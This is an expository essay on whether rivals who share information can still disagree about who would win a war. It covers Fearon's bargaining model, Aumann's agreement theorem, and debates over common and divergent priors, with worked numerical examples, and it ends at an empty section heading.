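# Divergent priors as a cause of war: can rivals who share all their information still disagree about who would win?

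## When two estimates of victory leave no room for a deal

In political science, the bargaining model of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two governments want the same territory, and fighting is an expensive way to settle who gets it. Wherever the border ends up, both would have been better off agreeing on it beforehand and avoiding the loss of soldiers and money. One old explanation for why they fight anyway is that each side expects to win, and political scientists have argued for some thirty years about how rational governments could come to expect that. Two AI systems from different developers may also read the same file and forecast different winners.

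The best-known version of the old answer is the historian Geoffrey Blainey's thesis in *The Causes of War* (1973; fourth edition, 2025) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the new edition, Lehmann quotes a passage from the book saying that most nations entered their wars more optimistic than they had reason to be, and that the leaders on each side expected victory. Lehmann's own recent example is Vladimir Putin, who in 2022 expected the invasion of Ukraine to take only weeks.

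Political scientists call it mutual optimism when two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. At least one estimate must be too high. Mutual optimism does not always lead to war, and how much of it is needed depends on the harm and expense of fighting.

### The range of deals

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out what later authors treat as the standard model. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 that they can split in any proportion. A's share is x and B's is 1 − x. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A thinks it would win with probability p_A. B thinks A would win with probability p_B, so it puts its own chances at 1 − p_B. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, whoever wins.

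For A, war is a gamble with an expected value of p_A − c_A: the chance of winning the whole prize, less the cost. A accepts any share at least that large. B expects 1 − p_B − c_B from war and accepts a deal as long as its own share, 1 − x, is no smaller. Rearranged, that means B will concede any x up to p_B + c_B. A deal exists only if the least A will take does not exceed the most B will give:

p_A − c_A ≤ p_B + c_B

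or, moving the terms around,

p_A − p_B ≤ c_A + c_B.

The left side of the inequality is the difference between the two forecasts, and the right side is the combined cost of fighting. The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions that both rivals prefer to war. It runs from p_A − c_A to p_B + c_B, cut off at 0 and 1 if either limit falls outside those values. If the two sides of the inequality are equal, one division remains, and both rivals are indifferent between it and fighting.

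When A and B agree about the odds, the left side is zero and the range is as wide as the combined costs. Fearon's central result is that, as long as fighting is costly, two sides with the same forecast always have deals that both prefer to war, which is why war needs explaining. In Fearon's illustration, two players can divide $100 between them, or each can pay $20 to go to war, with a 50 percent chance apiece of winning the full amount. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

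If both players are certain of victory, each expects war to be worth $100 − $20 = $80 and refuses anything less, but $100 can't be split to give both of them $80. Their forecasts differ by 1, the largest possible gap (p_A is 1 and p_B is 0), which exceeds their combined costs of 0.4.

Milder optimism can still leave room for a deal. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 60 percent, each values war at $40, and both would accept any split from 40–60 to 60–40. At 70 percent each, only an even split is acceptable to both. The table shows these cases and two others.

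| A's estimate that A wins | B's estimate that A wins | Cost to each side | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $20 | $30 | $70 | $40 |
| 60% | 40% | $20 | $40 | $60 | $20 |
| 70% | 30% | $20 | $50 | $50 | one split |
| 100% | 0% | $20 | $80 | $20 | none |
| 40% | 60% | $20 | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| 60% | 40% | $5 | $55 | $45 | none |

In the fifth row, both sides are pessimistic. Each gives itself only a 40 percent chance of winning and would settle for $20, so the range of possible deals is wider than when they agreed. High confidence on one side doesn't prevent a deal either, provided the other side roughly shares the forecast. If A rates its chances at 90 percent and B rates A's chances at 80 percent, A insists on at least $70 and B would give up everything to avoid the fight.

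The beliefs in the last row are the same as in the second, and only the cost of fighting differs. With costs of $20 each, the two sides' estimates could be up to 40 percentage points apart and still leave room for a deal. With costs of $5 each, the limit is 10 points, so two sides that each claim a 60 percent chance of winning have no deal they would both accept. Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the costs because, as Fearon points out, c_A and c_B measure the cost of war relative to what the sides stand to gain. If the stakes are $400 and war still costs each side $20, two sides at 60 percent will each demand $220, for a total of $440.

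Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake (a dislike of risk widens the range of acceptable deals) and that the prize can be divided. Fearon thinks truly indivisible stakes are rare, though the second assumption sounds doubtful for a throne or a holy city. Governments can pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns, and Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by holding lotteries for construction contracts.

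Fearon's third assumption, which matters more for what follows, is that there is one true probability p that A would win, and that rational states know that it exists even when they do not know its value. On this view, there are always possible deals in the range from p − c_A to p + c_B. Two governments that are both sure of winning have overlooked these deals, and each has a reason to wonder what the other knows.

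States can also go to war without disagreeing about the odds, a point on which Fearon corrects Blainey. Two sides can agree on p exactly and still fight because A underrates B's willingness to bear the costs of war and demands too much. A declining state may also attack now because its rising rival cannot commit to restraint later.

### Three ways to reach different odds

Fearon lists three possible reasons why two governments might give different odds on the same war. One is emotion. Leaders may come to believe their own rhetoric about the courage of their soldiers. Blainey's explanation is mostly of this kind. He traced optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", which is why Fearon and *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) both classify his account as non-rationalist. Another reason is complexity. War is complicated enough that analysts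 in two capitals could study the same technologies, doctrines and tactics and reach different conclusions about how the battle would go. The third is private information, meaning something relevant to the outcome that only one side knows, such as the state of its army, its plan of attack, its population's patience for a long war, or the intentions of an ally.

Fearon counts only private information as a fully rational source of disagreement. He rules out emotion immediately, but to rule out complexity he borrows an argument from the game theorist John Harsanyi.

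*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) gives an example in which two people estimate the chance that a coin will land heads on its next toss. Neither knows the coin's bias, and both begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking some body of evidence into account. These two people have a *common prior*, under which the chance of heads is 1/2. Each then tosses the coin once. The first person gets heads and the second gets tails, and each result is private information. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence, the first person's revised probability of heads, or *posterior*, is 2/3, and the second person's is 1/3. When they tell each other their posteriors, each can work out what the other saw. Both now know that the two tosses gave one head and one tail, so both revise their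 estimates to 1/2.

A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two people who announce their posteriors to each other, and trust each other, make those posteriors common knowledge. (Aumann's theorem is that people with a common prior cannot then go on holding different ones.)

The coin becomes a model of mutual optimism if "heads" stands for "A wins the war." A puts the probability of heads at 2/3 and B puts it at 1/3. If war costs each side $10, A wants at least $57 of the $100, but B will give up no more than $43. Once they share their information, they agree on 1/2, which leaves a $20 range of deals that both would accept.

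Harsanyi's doctrine, as Aumann reports it, is that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so any difference between rational people should trace back to something like those two tosses. Fearon applies this to war. Two general staffs with the same facts about weapons, strategy and morale should, if they are truly rational, arrive at the same odds. If they don't, they must differ in their ability to handle a hard problem. Fearon classes this as bounded rationality, the study of reasoners with limited powers of calculation. He finds it "entirely plausible" as an account of real governments but denies that it is a fully rationalist one.

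The exclusion of complexity therefore rests on a definition that Fearon himself describes as strict but standard. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (Harsanyi 1968), which Fearon cites, recommends that analysts use a "consistent" model, in which all the players' beliefs derive from a single underlying probability distribution, unless they have special reasons to do otherwise. It also extends the theory to "inconsistent" games, where no such distribution exists. Harsanyi's position is much weaker than the claim that rational people can never differ on the same evidence.

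### Why secrets alone do not explain a war

Private information can lead rational governments to disagree about who would win, but Fearon argues that it cannot explain war by itself. A government that knows its rival has secrets should distrust its own estimate, because the estimate leaves those secrets out. Both governments would gain by pooling what they know, since they would then share one forecast, and a shared forecast always leaves a range of deals that both prefer to war. A rationalist therefore also has to explain what prevents them from sharing their information.

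Fearon's answer is that bargaining gives each side a reason to misrepresent itself. Both sides want some deal in the range, but each wants the terms that favour it most, and a side can expect better terms if it seems stronger or more resolute than it is. If A took less territory whenever B announced that it would fight, every B would make the announcement, including one with no intention of fighting, and A would learn nothing from it. In Fearon's model, announcements that carry no penalty change neither A's demand nor the overall risk of war. To persuade A, a resolute B has to do something that an irresolute B would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its army, and steps like that can themselves bring on the war.

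States also have reasons to hide their strength. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought their forces would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Suppose, for illustration, that "almost certainly" meant 90 percent. The two forecasts would then have been 40 points apart, and no deal could have satisfied both governments unless the combined costs of war were at least 40 percent of what was at stake.

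Japan had the better information. Its intelligence service clearly understood Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army that few outsiders had seen fight. Most historians agree that Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it. The case fits Fearon's account fairly well, though perhaps not completely. One of the historians he cites reports that many Russians derided the Japanese military. Japanese secrecy may have encouraged this, but contempt for another nation can exist without secrecy.

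Slantchev and Tarar show how bargaining under such secrecy ends in war, using a model in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose, for example, that B makes the offer, $100 is at stake, and war costs each side $20. A is either strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 percent chance, and only A knows which. A strong A will refuse anything below $50, while a weak A will accept $10. If B offers $50, peace is certain and B keeps $50. If B offers $10, it keeps $90 when A is weak and fights a war worth $10 to it when A is strong. B does better with the low offer whenever it thinks A is more likely weak than strong. If B puts the chance of a strong A at 40 percent, it offers $10, expects to get $58 on average, and ends up at war if A is strong.

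In this example, B puts A's overall chance of winning at 46 percent, while a strong A puts its own chance at 70 percent. The gap of 24 points is well below the combined cost of 40, so both sides would rather accept any deal that gives A between $50 and $66 than fight. They still fight because B takes a chance on better terms. Slantchev and Tarar insist that in the rationalist models, optimism leads to war because optimistic sides take risks in bargaining, and that it need not make both sides prefer war to every possible deal.

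If A has no secret, B no longer has to gamble on what A will accept. B knows exactly what that is, and either offers it or decides that war is better. In this simple one-offer setting, two sides that openly disagree will fight only when their forecasts differ by more than the combined cost of fighting.

### When there is nothing left to tell

Fearon's definition rules out two rational sides disagreeing openly by that much, but the end of the article concedes that bounded rationality may do more than military secrets to explain why states disagree about which of them is stronger. If hidden strength often affected the odds, a leader who met unexpected stubbornness in a crisis should have concluded that the rival was stronger than it looked, and lowered the estimate of victory. In diplomatic history, leaders often revise their views of a rival's willingness to fight in this way, but Fearon knew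 of no clear instance in which one revised the estimate of winning.

This is one scholar's reading of the record, not a systematic count. Leaders who expect bluffing have some excuse for ignoring a rival's show of confidence. But the excuse is weak, because the same leaders did learn about resolve from rivals who had every reason to bluff about that too. Governments often seem to treat a rival's confidence in victory as a mistake, when under the private-information account they should treat it as new information.

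Aumann's coin can show what that would look like without any faulty arithmetic. Suppose the story is the same except that the second person starts with a lean towards tails, as strong as if two earlier tosses had come up tails, although no such tosses took place. This person's prior probability of heads is 1/4, while the first person's is 1/2. They make their tosses, get one head and one tail between them, and tell each other everything. The first person's estimate is now 1/2 and the second's is 1/3. Neither is hiding anything or has misapplied Bayes's rule, and each can follow exactly how the other reached their estimate.

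These two have *divergent priors*, which are different starting probabilities that do not come from different information. Heads again stands for a victory by A. The forecasts differ by about 17 points. If fighting costs each side $20, a deal is still possible. If it costs each side $5, A wants at least $45 and B will concede only about $38. They have already exchanged their information honestly, so inspectors and shared intelligence, which might have helped Russia and Japan, would not close this gap.

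On Harsanyi's view, as Fearon applies it, at least one of the two rivals is less than fully rational. Other political scientists build on the opposite premise, including Smith and Stam (2006), who defend a model in which two nations hold different priors about who would win in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*. They argue that analysts with the same data can have different ideas of how wars work without any of them reasoning badly. The dispute is over whether the complexity of the world can by itself lead rational parties to war, or whether every such case is ultimately explained by a secret or an error.

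## Aumann's theorem and the dispute over common priors

Whether every rational disagreement comes from private information or an error depends on how often the conditions of one short theorem hold. Aumann published the theorem in 1976 with "some diffidence" because he considered the mathematics trivial once the right framework was in place.

If two people have a common prior, each revises it by Bayes's rule, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, then by Aumann's theorem those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have quite different information and neither learns what the other has seen.

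Suppose A announces that it has an even chance of winning a war against B, while B announces that A's chance is one in three. Both estimates are common knowledge, and neither side revises its own. Aumann's theorem implies that either they began with different priors or at least one of them has misapplied Bayes's rule.

### Four states and a conversation

Aumann uses a small example to prove that two sides can still disagree even if each knows the other's probability estimate. If we replace his abstract event with a war, the example has four possible situations, which theorists call *states* (states of the world, not countries). Both governments start by treating states 1, 2, 3 and 4 as equally likely. A would win in states 1 and 4 and lose in states 2 and 3.

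A's intelligence service can find out only whether the true state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. B's can find out only whether the true state is 4, so it sorts the states into {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Such a sorting is called an *information partition*, and its groups are called cells. Each government knows which of its own cells contains the true state, but cannot tell apart the states within that cell. Each also knows the other's partition, but not always which of the other's cells contains the true state.

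Suppose the true state is 1. A knows only that the state is 1 or 2, and it wins in one of the two, so it puts its chance of winning at 1/2. B knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and A wins in one of the three, so B puts A's chance at 1/3.

Even before anyone speaks, each knows the other's estimate. A knows that B's is 1/3, because B would give that figure in both state 1 and state 2. B knows that A's is 1/2, because A wins in exactly one state of each of A's cells. But B cannot rule out state 3, in which A would know only that the state was 3 or 4, and so would not know whether B's estimate was 1/3 or 1. B's estimate is therefore not common knowledge, and the theorem does not yet apply.

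Now let the two governments announce their estimates in turn, honestly.

| Speaker | Estimate that A wins | What everyone can now rule out | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | nothing, since A would say 1/2 in either cell | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1/3 | state 4, where B would say 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| A | 1/2 | state 3, where A would now say 0 | 1, 2 |
| B | 1/2 | nothing more | 1, 2 |

B's first announcement matters even though A already knew that B's estimate was 1/3, because afterwards B can be sure that A knows it. When A then repeats 1/2, B learns that A is not looking at {3, 4}, which B could not have learned from the same figure two steps earlier. If A had been looking at {3, 4}, B's announcement would have ruled out state 4, leaving only state 3, and A's estimate would have fallen to 0.

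With $100 at stake and costs of $5 each, the rivals' initial estimates left no room for a deal. After the fourth announcement, both expect an even fight, and any split that gives A between $45 and $55 is acceptable to both. Neither has shared an intelligence report, but both have told the truth about their estimates, which Fearon thinks rivals in a crisis have good reason not to do.

The economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that conversations of this kind always end in agreement if the number of states is finite. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 2023) restates the result and sets out the procedure formally. After each announcement, the listener discards every state in which the speaker would have named a different number. Because the list of states is finite, it can shrink only a finite number of times. Once no announcement shortens it further,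 the estimates are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies. Later theorems put bounds on the messages and computation required.

The procedure is hard for the listener. In Aumann's coin example, three heads in four tosses give the same posterior, 2/3, as a single toss that lands heads. A listener who hears "2/3" without knowing the number of tosses must guess, and may need several more rounds to work it out. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, an essay by Wei Dai, points out that each side has to know the other's partition exactly and that one mistake can invalidate the whole chain of inferences. The two sides would usually find it easier to tell each other what they know.

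Agreement also doesn't guarantee that either side is right. Suppose A will win if two secret facts match and lose otherwise, each fact is equally likely to go either way, and each government knows one of them. Both governments put A's chance of winning at 1/2 whatever they have seen, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although they could have named the winner by pooling their facts. Their agreement may still be enough to keep the peace, since a bargaining range requires only that they share a forecast, even if it is wrong.

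### Why the estimates must meet

Aumann's proof takes averages over a set of states, P. The set starts with the true state and every state that A cannot rule out there. It then gains every state that B could not rule out in any of those, and so on, alternating between A and B until there are no new states to add. An event is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state in P. Before the conversation above, P contains all four states, because A's cell adds state 2 to state 1, B's cell adds state 3, and A's other cell adds state 4.

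P consists of whole cells of A's partition. If A's posterior for the event E is common knowledge, A must have the same posterior, q_A, in every one of those cells. Within each cell, call it C, the definition of a conditional probability gives

p(E and C) = q_A × p(C).

Adding these up over all of A's cells in P gives p(E and P) = q_A × p(P). The probability of E given P is therefore q_A, because it is an average of A's posteriors in those cells, which all equal q_A. P also consists of whole cells of B's partition, so the same calculation shows that the probability of E given P is q_B. Since A and B have the same prior, this is the same probability, so q_A = q_B.

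The proof uses the common prior only in that last step. If A and B have different priors, A's posteriors average out to A's probability of E given P, and B's average out to B's probability of E given P. Bayes's rule does not require these two probabilities to be equal.

In a variation of the example, A still treats the four states as equally likely, but B gives them probabilities of 1/6, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/4. Each side knows the other's prior. The true state is again 1, and the governments have the same partitions as before. A says 1/2. B says 2/9, so everyone can rule out state 4. A repeats 1/2, so everyone can rule out state 3. B then raises its estimate to 1/3, and neither side changes its estimate after that.

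After their conversation, both governments know that the truth is state 1 or state 2, and they would learn nothing more by opening all their files. State 1 might be that A's tanks get across the marshes, and state 2 that they sink. A thinks the two equally likely, while B thinks sinking is twice as likely as crossing. Their probabilities of a crossing therefore stay at 1/2 and 1/3, like those of the two coin-tossers with divergent priors, and they still have no deal if war would cost each of them $5.

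### What a public disagreement proves

Apparently rational people often disagree openly, which, by Aumann's theorem, suggests that they have different priors. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, called this perhaps the most compelling argument against the assumption. Aumann had anticipated it in 1976, when he noted that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily about subjective probabilities". He did not think this proved that their priors differed, because each person might suspect the other of a systematic bias, such as a habit of disregarding unpleasant information.

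Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, found further gaps in the argument. Aumann's proof works only if the two people have common knowledge of several things besides their posteriors: which prior they share, that both update by Bayes's rule and only on truths, and that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Lederman relaxes these assumptions one at a time and constructs cases in which two people share a prior and update correctly but still publicly disagree. Doubt about the prior could have this effect because, if B suspects that A started with an unusual prior, B can't tell whether A's posterior of 1/2 reflects that prior or what A's spies reported.

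Critics of the common prior assumption often cite the stock market. If all investors had a common prior, an offer to sell a share would alert the buyer that the seller knew something bad, and purely speculative trade would stop. Such trade continues, but *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, which later questions the common prior, first lists several possible reasons other than differing priors, including attitudes to risk, the cost of exchanging information, and errors in sending or receiving it.

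A long stalemate in negotiation does not prove that the two sides have different priors. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could be the opening of a conversation between two rational people with a common prior. The only restriction is that if one of them announces 0 or 1, the other must immediately agree. In one of their examples, one speaker says 3/4 three times, and the other answers 1/4 twice before switching to 3/4. Such disagreement can last for any finite number of rounds. The information partitions that produce these exchanges are contrived, and nobody suggests that ordinary diplomacy works this way. Still, the minutes of a negotiation would not be enough to show whether the two sides had different priors or were slowly passing information.

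Further questions would not help either. Suppose an interviewer asks A for its forecast, then for its estimate of B's forecast, then for its estimate of what B thinks A's forecast is, and does the same with B, for any finite number of rounds. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that in models with finitely many states, some common prior will fit all the answers, provided that the two original priors treat the same states as possible. Assuming a common prior makes a difference only when the levels of belief about belief continue without end, as they do in common knowledge.

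The historical record is therefore poor evidence for either side of the dispute. Rivals who disagreed openly for years before a war may have had divergent priors, or they may have had a common prior but imperfect common knowledge.

### Does reason supply a starting point?

The remaining question is whether rational agents may have different priors. Bayes's rule doesn't settle this, since both governments in the marshes example follow it correctly.

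Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, traces two motives behind Harsanyi's doctrine that rational players share a common prior. The first is convenience. If everyone starts with the same prior, a theorist can treat a game in which players are unsure about each other as one in which "Nature" moves first and deals each player some information, and standard methods then apply. The second is Harsanyi's view that only one set of subjective probabilities is rational in a given situation. He proposed criteria for finding it, such as simplicity and the principle of indifference (treat possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another). Philosophers debate a close relative of this view, the *Uniqueness Thesis*, which holds that a body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to any given claim. Lederman defends the thesis against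 the argument from public disagreement.

Harsanyi's criteria give a general staff little help in estimating the chance of victory. An analyst who divides the future into "A wins" and "A does not win" and applies the principle of indifference gives A a 1/2 chance of winning. Another who divides it into victory, defeat and stalemate gives A 1/3. Someone would have to show that one of these divisions is the rational one, and it is hard to see how to do that for something as complicated as a war.

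Hédoin has a different objection, which applies to any event that depends on what people decide. The right probability for such an event depends on the participants' own beliefs. Even if there were an approved set of criteria for choosing a prior, Ann could safely use them to predict Bob only if she believed that Bob used them too, and the criteria alone do not establish that he does. This objection seems right for the parts of a war that depend on expectations, such as whether a garrison surrenders because it thinks the others will, but it has less force for physical facts such as the range of a gun.

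In the standard theory of decisions, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, a person's choices reveal both a utility function, which measures how much the person wants each result, and a set of probabilities. The theory derives both separately for each individual, so Morris asks why economists let utilities vary from person to person but not probabilities. A common reply is that a theorist who can choose priors freely could explain anything. Hédoin, drawing on Morris, points out that a theorist who can choose preferences freely can do that too. The worry still has some force in the study of war, and Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, press it against Smith and Stam.

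Morris's question is a good criticism of economists' habits but a weaker argument about rationality, because a forecast can be mistaken in a way that a taste cannot. A government may well be wrong to think it has a 90 percent chance of taking a province, whereas wanting the province isn't a factual mistake. But a single war is a poor test of a forecast. A victory for A would not refute B's estimate of one in three, and the two governments may not fight often enough to find out whose figures were better.

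#### Gul's objection and Aumann's replies

In 1987 Aumann argued that players who are rational in Savage's sense and have a common prior will play a correlated equilibrium. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, replied by asking what the prior in such a model represents. It might describe beliefs the players actually held before they received their separate information, but nothing in Savage's theory implies that those beliefs were identical or that the players had common knowledge of them. Alternatively, the model might describe only the players' present beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. The prior is then just notation for those beliefs, and it is unclear what someone who calls it "common" is claiming about the players.

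Two governments on the brink of war fit the second description better, because they never agreed on the odds before they began gathering intelligence.

Aumann answered Gul in the same year. According to Hédoin, he models players who acquire information over time, and assumes that players with the same information have the same probabilities and that players who learn something update by Bayes's rule. Together, these assumptions imply that the players have a common prior. The players need never actually have had the same information. Aumann defends such hypothetical stages by arguing that axiomatic arguments generally depend on "hypothetical, artificial situations that never existed".

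That is a fair answer to the complaint about a fictional past, but it does not show that rational people must have the same prior. It assumes that the same information produces the same probabilities, which is already Harsanyi's doctrine. Hédoin calls the defence tautological for this reason, and it is hard to disagree. Aumann also wrote that there was "no evidence or even argument" that different priors were tenable when commonly known. Hédoin offers sports betting as a counterexample, but bettors may have private tips or overrate their own judgment, so the example is less convincing than he suggests.

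Bonanno and Nehring (1996) dealt with the other half of Gul's complaint by restating the assumption in terms of present beliefs alone, with no earlier stage. Roughly, they replace the shared past with the condition that there is no public disagreement about anything, including the probability of any event and the expected value of any quantity. The common prior then has a clear meaning even for A and B on the brink of war, but the restatement doesn't explain why rational people should satisfy it.

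Gilboa (1992) recounts in *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired* that Aumann made a more ambitious argument in a 1985 working paper, then cut it before publication. He argued that people differ because of what they have learned and, from birth, because of their genes, but that genes can be treated as further information. Each person can then be thought of as a reasoning entity that hasn't yet found out which genes it will get. Nothing distinguishes these "empty shells" from one another, so they must have the same prior.

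Gilboa's first doubt is that the argument assumes people are naturally the same and that only their differences need explaining. One could just as well assume the opposite and answer "Why should people differ?" with "Why not?" Aumann dropped the argument because of a subtler flaw. Two shells with identical contents can still disagree if those contents include the word "I". If both contain the sentence "I am smarter than the other one," they are exact copies subjectively, but objectively they have opposite beliefs about which of them is smarter.

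This closely resembles Blainey's account of how wars begin. Two general staffs could read the same textbooks, admire the same generals, and both believe that "our soldiers are better than theirs." Each would expect to win, even though an outsider would notice no difference between them.

### Where a prior comes from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tries to restrict priors without assuming that rational people must agree. He asks what an agent can consistently believe about the process that gave it its prior. If someone discovered that their firm belief in singing fleas came from an experimenter tampering with their brain, they would probably want to drop it. Hanson suggests that it might be just as irrational to be more optimistic than one's sister merely because of a genetic lottery.

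In an ordinary model nobody can even raise the question, because each agent's prior is the same in every state and everyone knows what it is. Hanson therefore adds an imaginary earlier stage at which an agent does not yet know which priors it and the others will get. The probabilities it would have at that stage are its *pre-prior*, written q. Different agents may have different pre-priors. The one constraint is a condition that Hanson calls *pre-rationality*, which for A is

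q_A(E | p_A, p_B) = p_A(E).

A's prior, p_A, must give any event E the same probability that A's pre-prior gives E once A learns that it was assigned p_A and B was assigned p_B. In other words, A's prior must be the one A would have reached by treating the assignment of priors as one more piece of evidence.

Pre-rationality is a stronger condition than it looks. Suppose people raised in one military tradition give A a 70 percent chance of beating B, and people raised in another give it a 30 percent chance. A's officers happened to grow up in the first tradition and B's in the second, but it could have been the other way round. Pre-rationality requires A's pre-prior to give A a 70 percent chance of victory under the actual assignment and a 30 percent chance under the reverse one. But if A thinks a fair coin toss, unconnected with either army, decided who got which tradition, the result of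 the toss should not change its estimate. The estimate would have to be the same under both assignments, so A cannot hold these beliefs and still be pre-rational.

A can keep its 70 percent forecast only by believing that the coin was biased towards the truth. If A regarded the two assignments as equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes's rule it must think that the actual assignment had a 70 percent chance if A was going to win the war and a 30 percent chance if A was going to lose. To keep its own forecast, B must think the chance was 30 percent if A was going to win and 70 percent if not. The two governments therefore disagree about the coin as well as the war, and this disagreement about the coin is the "origin dispute" in Hanson's title.

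Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that their own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only if a smaller universe were really more likely, and that the other astronomer's prior tracks the truth only to the extent that it follows their own. They can't attribute their disagreement to genes, because under Mendel's rules siblings draw their genes by the same random process, and the draw has no connection with the size of the universe. Hanson thinks culture is little better as an explanation. There is not much reason to suppose that some children are better than others at picking up accurate attitudes from the adults around them, and if some do extract more from what they hear, that is a difference in information rather than in priors.

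Hanson's argument is better than the one about empty shells because it requires only that each agent be consistent with itself. It also allows an agent to believe that its own prior came from a more reliable source. Hanson later titled a blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, but that claim is stronger than the theorem he proved, which also assumes that the agents agree closely enough about where their priors came from.

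Pre-rationality is open to question. The imaginary agent that waits to learn its prior is as fictional as the earlier stage that Gul objected to, and Gilboa's doubts about the shells apply to it too. In Savage's theory, probabilities come from preferences between gambles, and it is not obvious what an agent that does not exist yet would prefer. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay on Hanson's paper, describes the requirement as treating the details of one's creation like an update, and concludes that the case for it is worth careful thought but "not clearly right".

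A person might also reject Hanson's argument from the start. All reasoning has to begin somewhere, and every starting point has some cause. If an accidental origin were enough to discredit a prior, it would also discredit the priors that all humans share because of how the species evolved. Hanson would presumably reply that he objects to using an individual accident as a reason to disagree with someone who had a different accident, not to priors that everyone shares.

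There is also a technical way around Hanson's result about exchanged priors, which depends on what A thinks would be true if A had received B's prior and B had received A's. If A gives that possibility a probability of zero, the conditional probability is undefined and Hanson's condition doesn't constrain A's prior. A government could claim that it would not be the same government with its rival's outlook. This sounds evasive when the difference is a gene or a childhood, but perhaps less so when it is a society's whole way of thinking about war.

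The pre-rationality condition doesn't specify what an agent should do if it accepts the condition but finds that it has violated it. A might abandon its 70 percent, or decide that the coin must have been loaded after all. If both governments replace the priors that chance gave them with their pre-priors, those may differ too, since Hanson does not require them to be the same. One can then ask where the pre-priors came from, and the same question applies to any earlier beliefs behind them.

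A general staff would have to explain why its own tradition deserves more trust than the enemy's. If its officers admit that they would have made the enemy's forecast had they grown up across the border, and can point to nothing that makes their own upbringing more reliable, they cannot consistently keep a different forecast. They may answer that their doctrine survived three wars while the enemy's has never been tested in one. That would be a good reason, but it is also evidence they could share with the enemy.

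## Theorems on whether shared evidence and discussion remove disagreement

Both general staffs could study the record of those three wars, which should bring their forecasts closer together. With enough such evidence, an officer's nationality should hardly affect the forecast. Economists often defend the common prior this way. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, trace the argument to Savage, who thought that Bayesians would eventually learn the truth from informative signals unless they had given it a probability of zero. Two people who saw the same signals would then eventually agree, however far apart they started.

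### How evidence outweighs a prior

Suppose the stronger army is sure to win a war between A and B, but nobody knows which army is stronger. A puts the odds that its own army is stronger at 9 to 1, and B puts them at 1 to 9, so A gives itself a 90 percent chance of winning and B gives A a 10 percent chance. Both governments then watch a series of public trials. A's army passes each trial with probability 2/3 if it is the stronger one and 1/3 if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, each pass doubles both governments' odds that A's army is stronger, and each failure halves them.

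| Passes minus failures | A's forecast that A wins | B's forecast that A wins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| 4 | 99.3% | 64.0% | 35 points |
| 7 | 99.9% | 93.4% | 6.5 points |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.1% | 0.9 points |

If war costs each side $20 of a $100 prize, a lead of four passes is enough to make a deal possible. If it costs each side $5, they need a lead of seven. After ten straight passes, the gap falls from 0.8 to about 0.01.

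The ratio between the two sides' odds stays at 81 to 1 throughout the trials. The two forecasts converge only because both approach 100 percent. Ten passes and ten failures would leave both forecasts where they began. If A's army is the stronger, it takes about 30 trials on average for passes to outnumber failures by ten.

The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Two people with different priors watch the same endless sequence of events, and each updates by Bayes's rule. If neither rules out anything that the other thinks possible, their predictions about the rest of the sequence will merge. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, paraphrase this condition, called *absolute continuity*, as agreeing on what events are possible. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*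 explains, the result covers the whole future path and not just the next event, so the largest difference between the two people's probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. If only A meets the condition, ruling out nothing that B thinks possible, B can still be sure that A's predictions will approach B's.

The condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, and another is certain that it's one-third. Both think any sequence of a thousand tosses is possible. But each gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads that the other considers certain, so the theorem doesn't apply, and after a million tosses they will still predict two-thirds and one-third. A general staff that treats its doctrine as beyond question is in much the same position.

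Two rivals in a crisis would also fail to meet the theorem's requirement that both see the same sequence of trials, because they keep many of their trials secret. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes, and a crisis may last only a few weeks.

### When the same signal means different things

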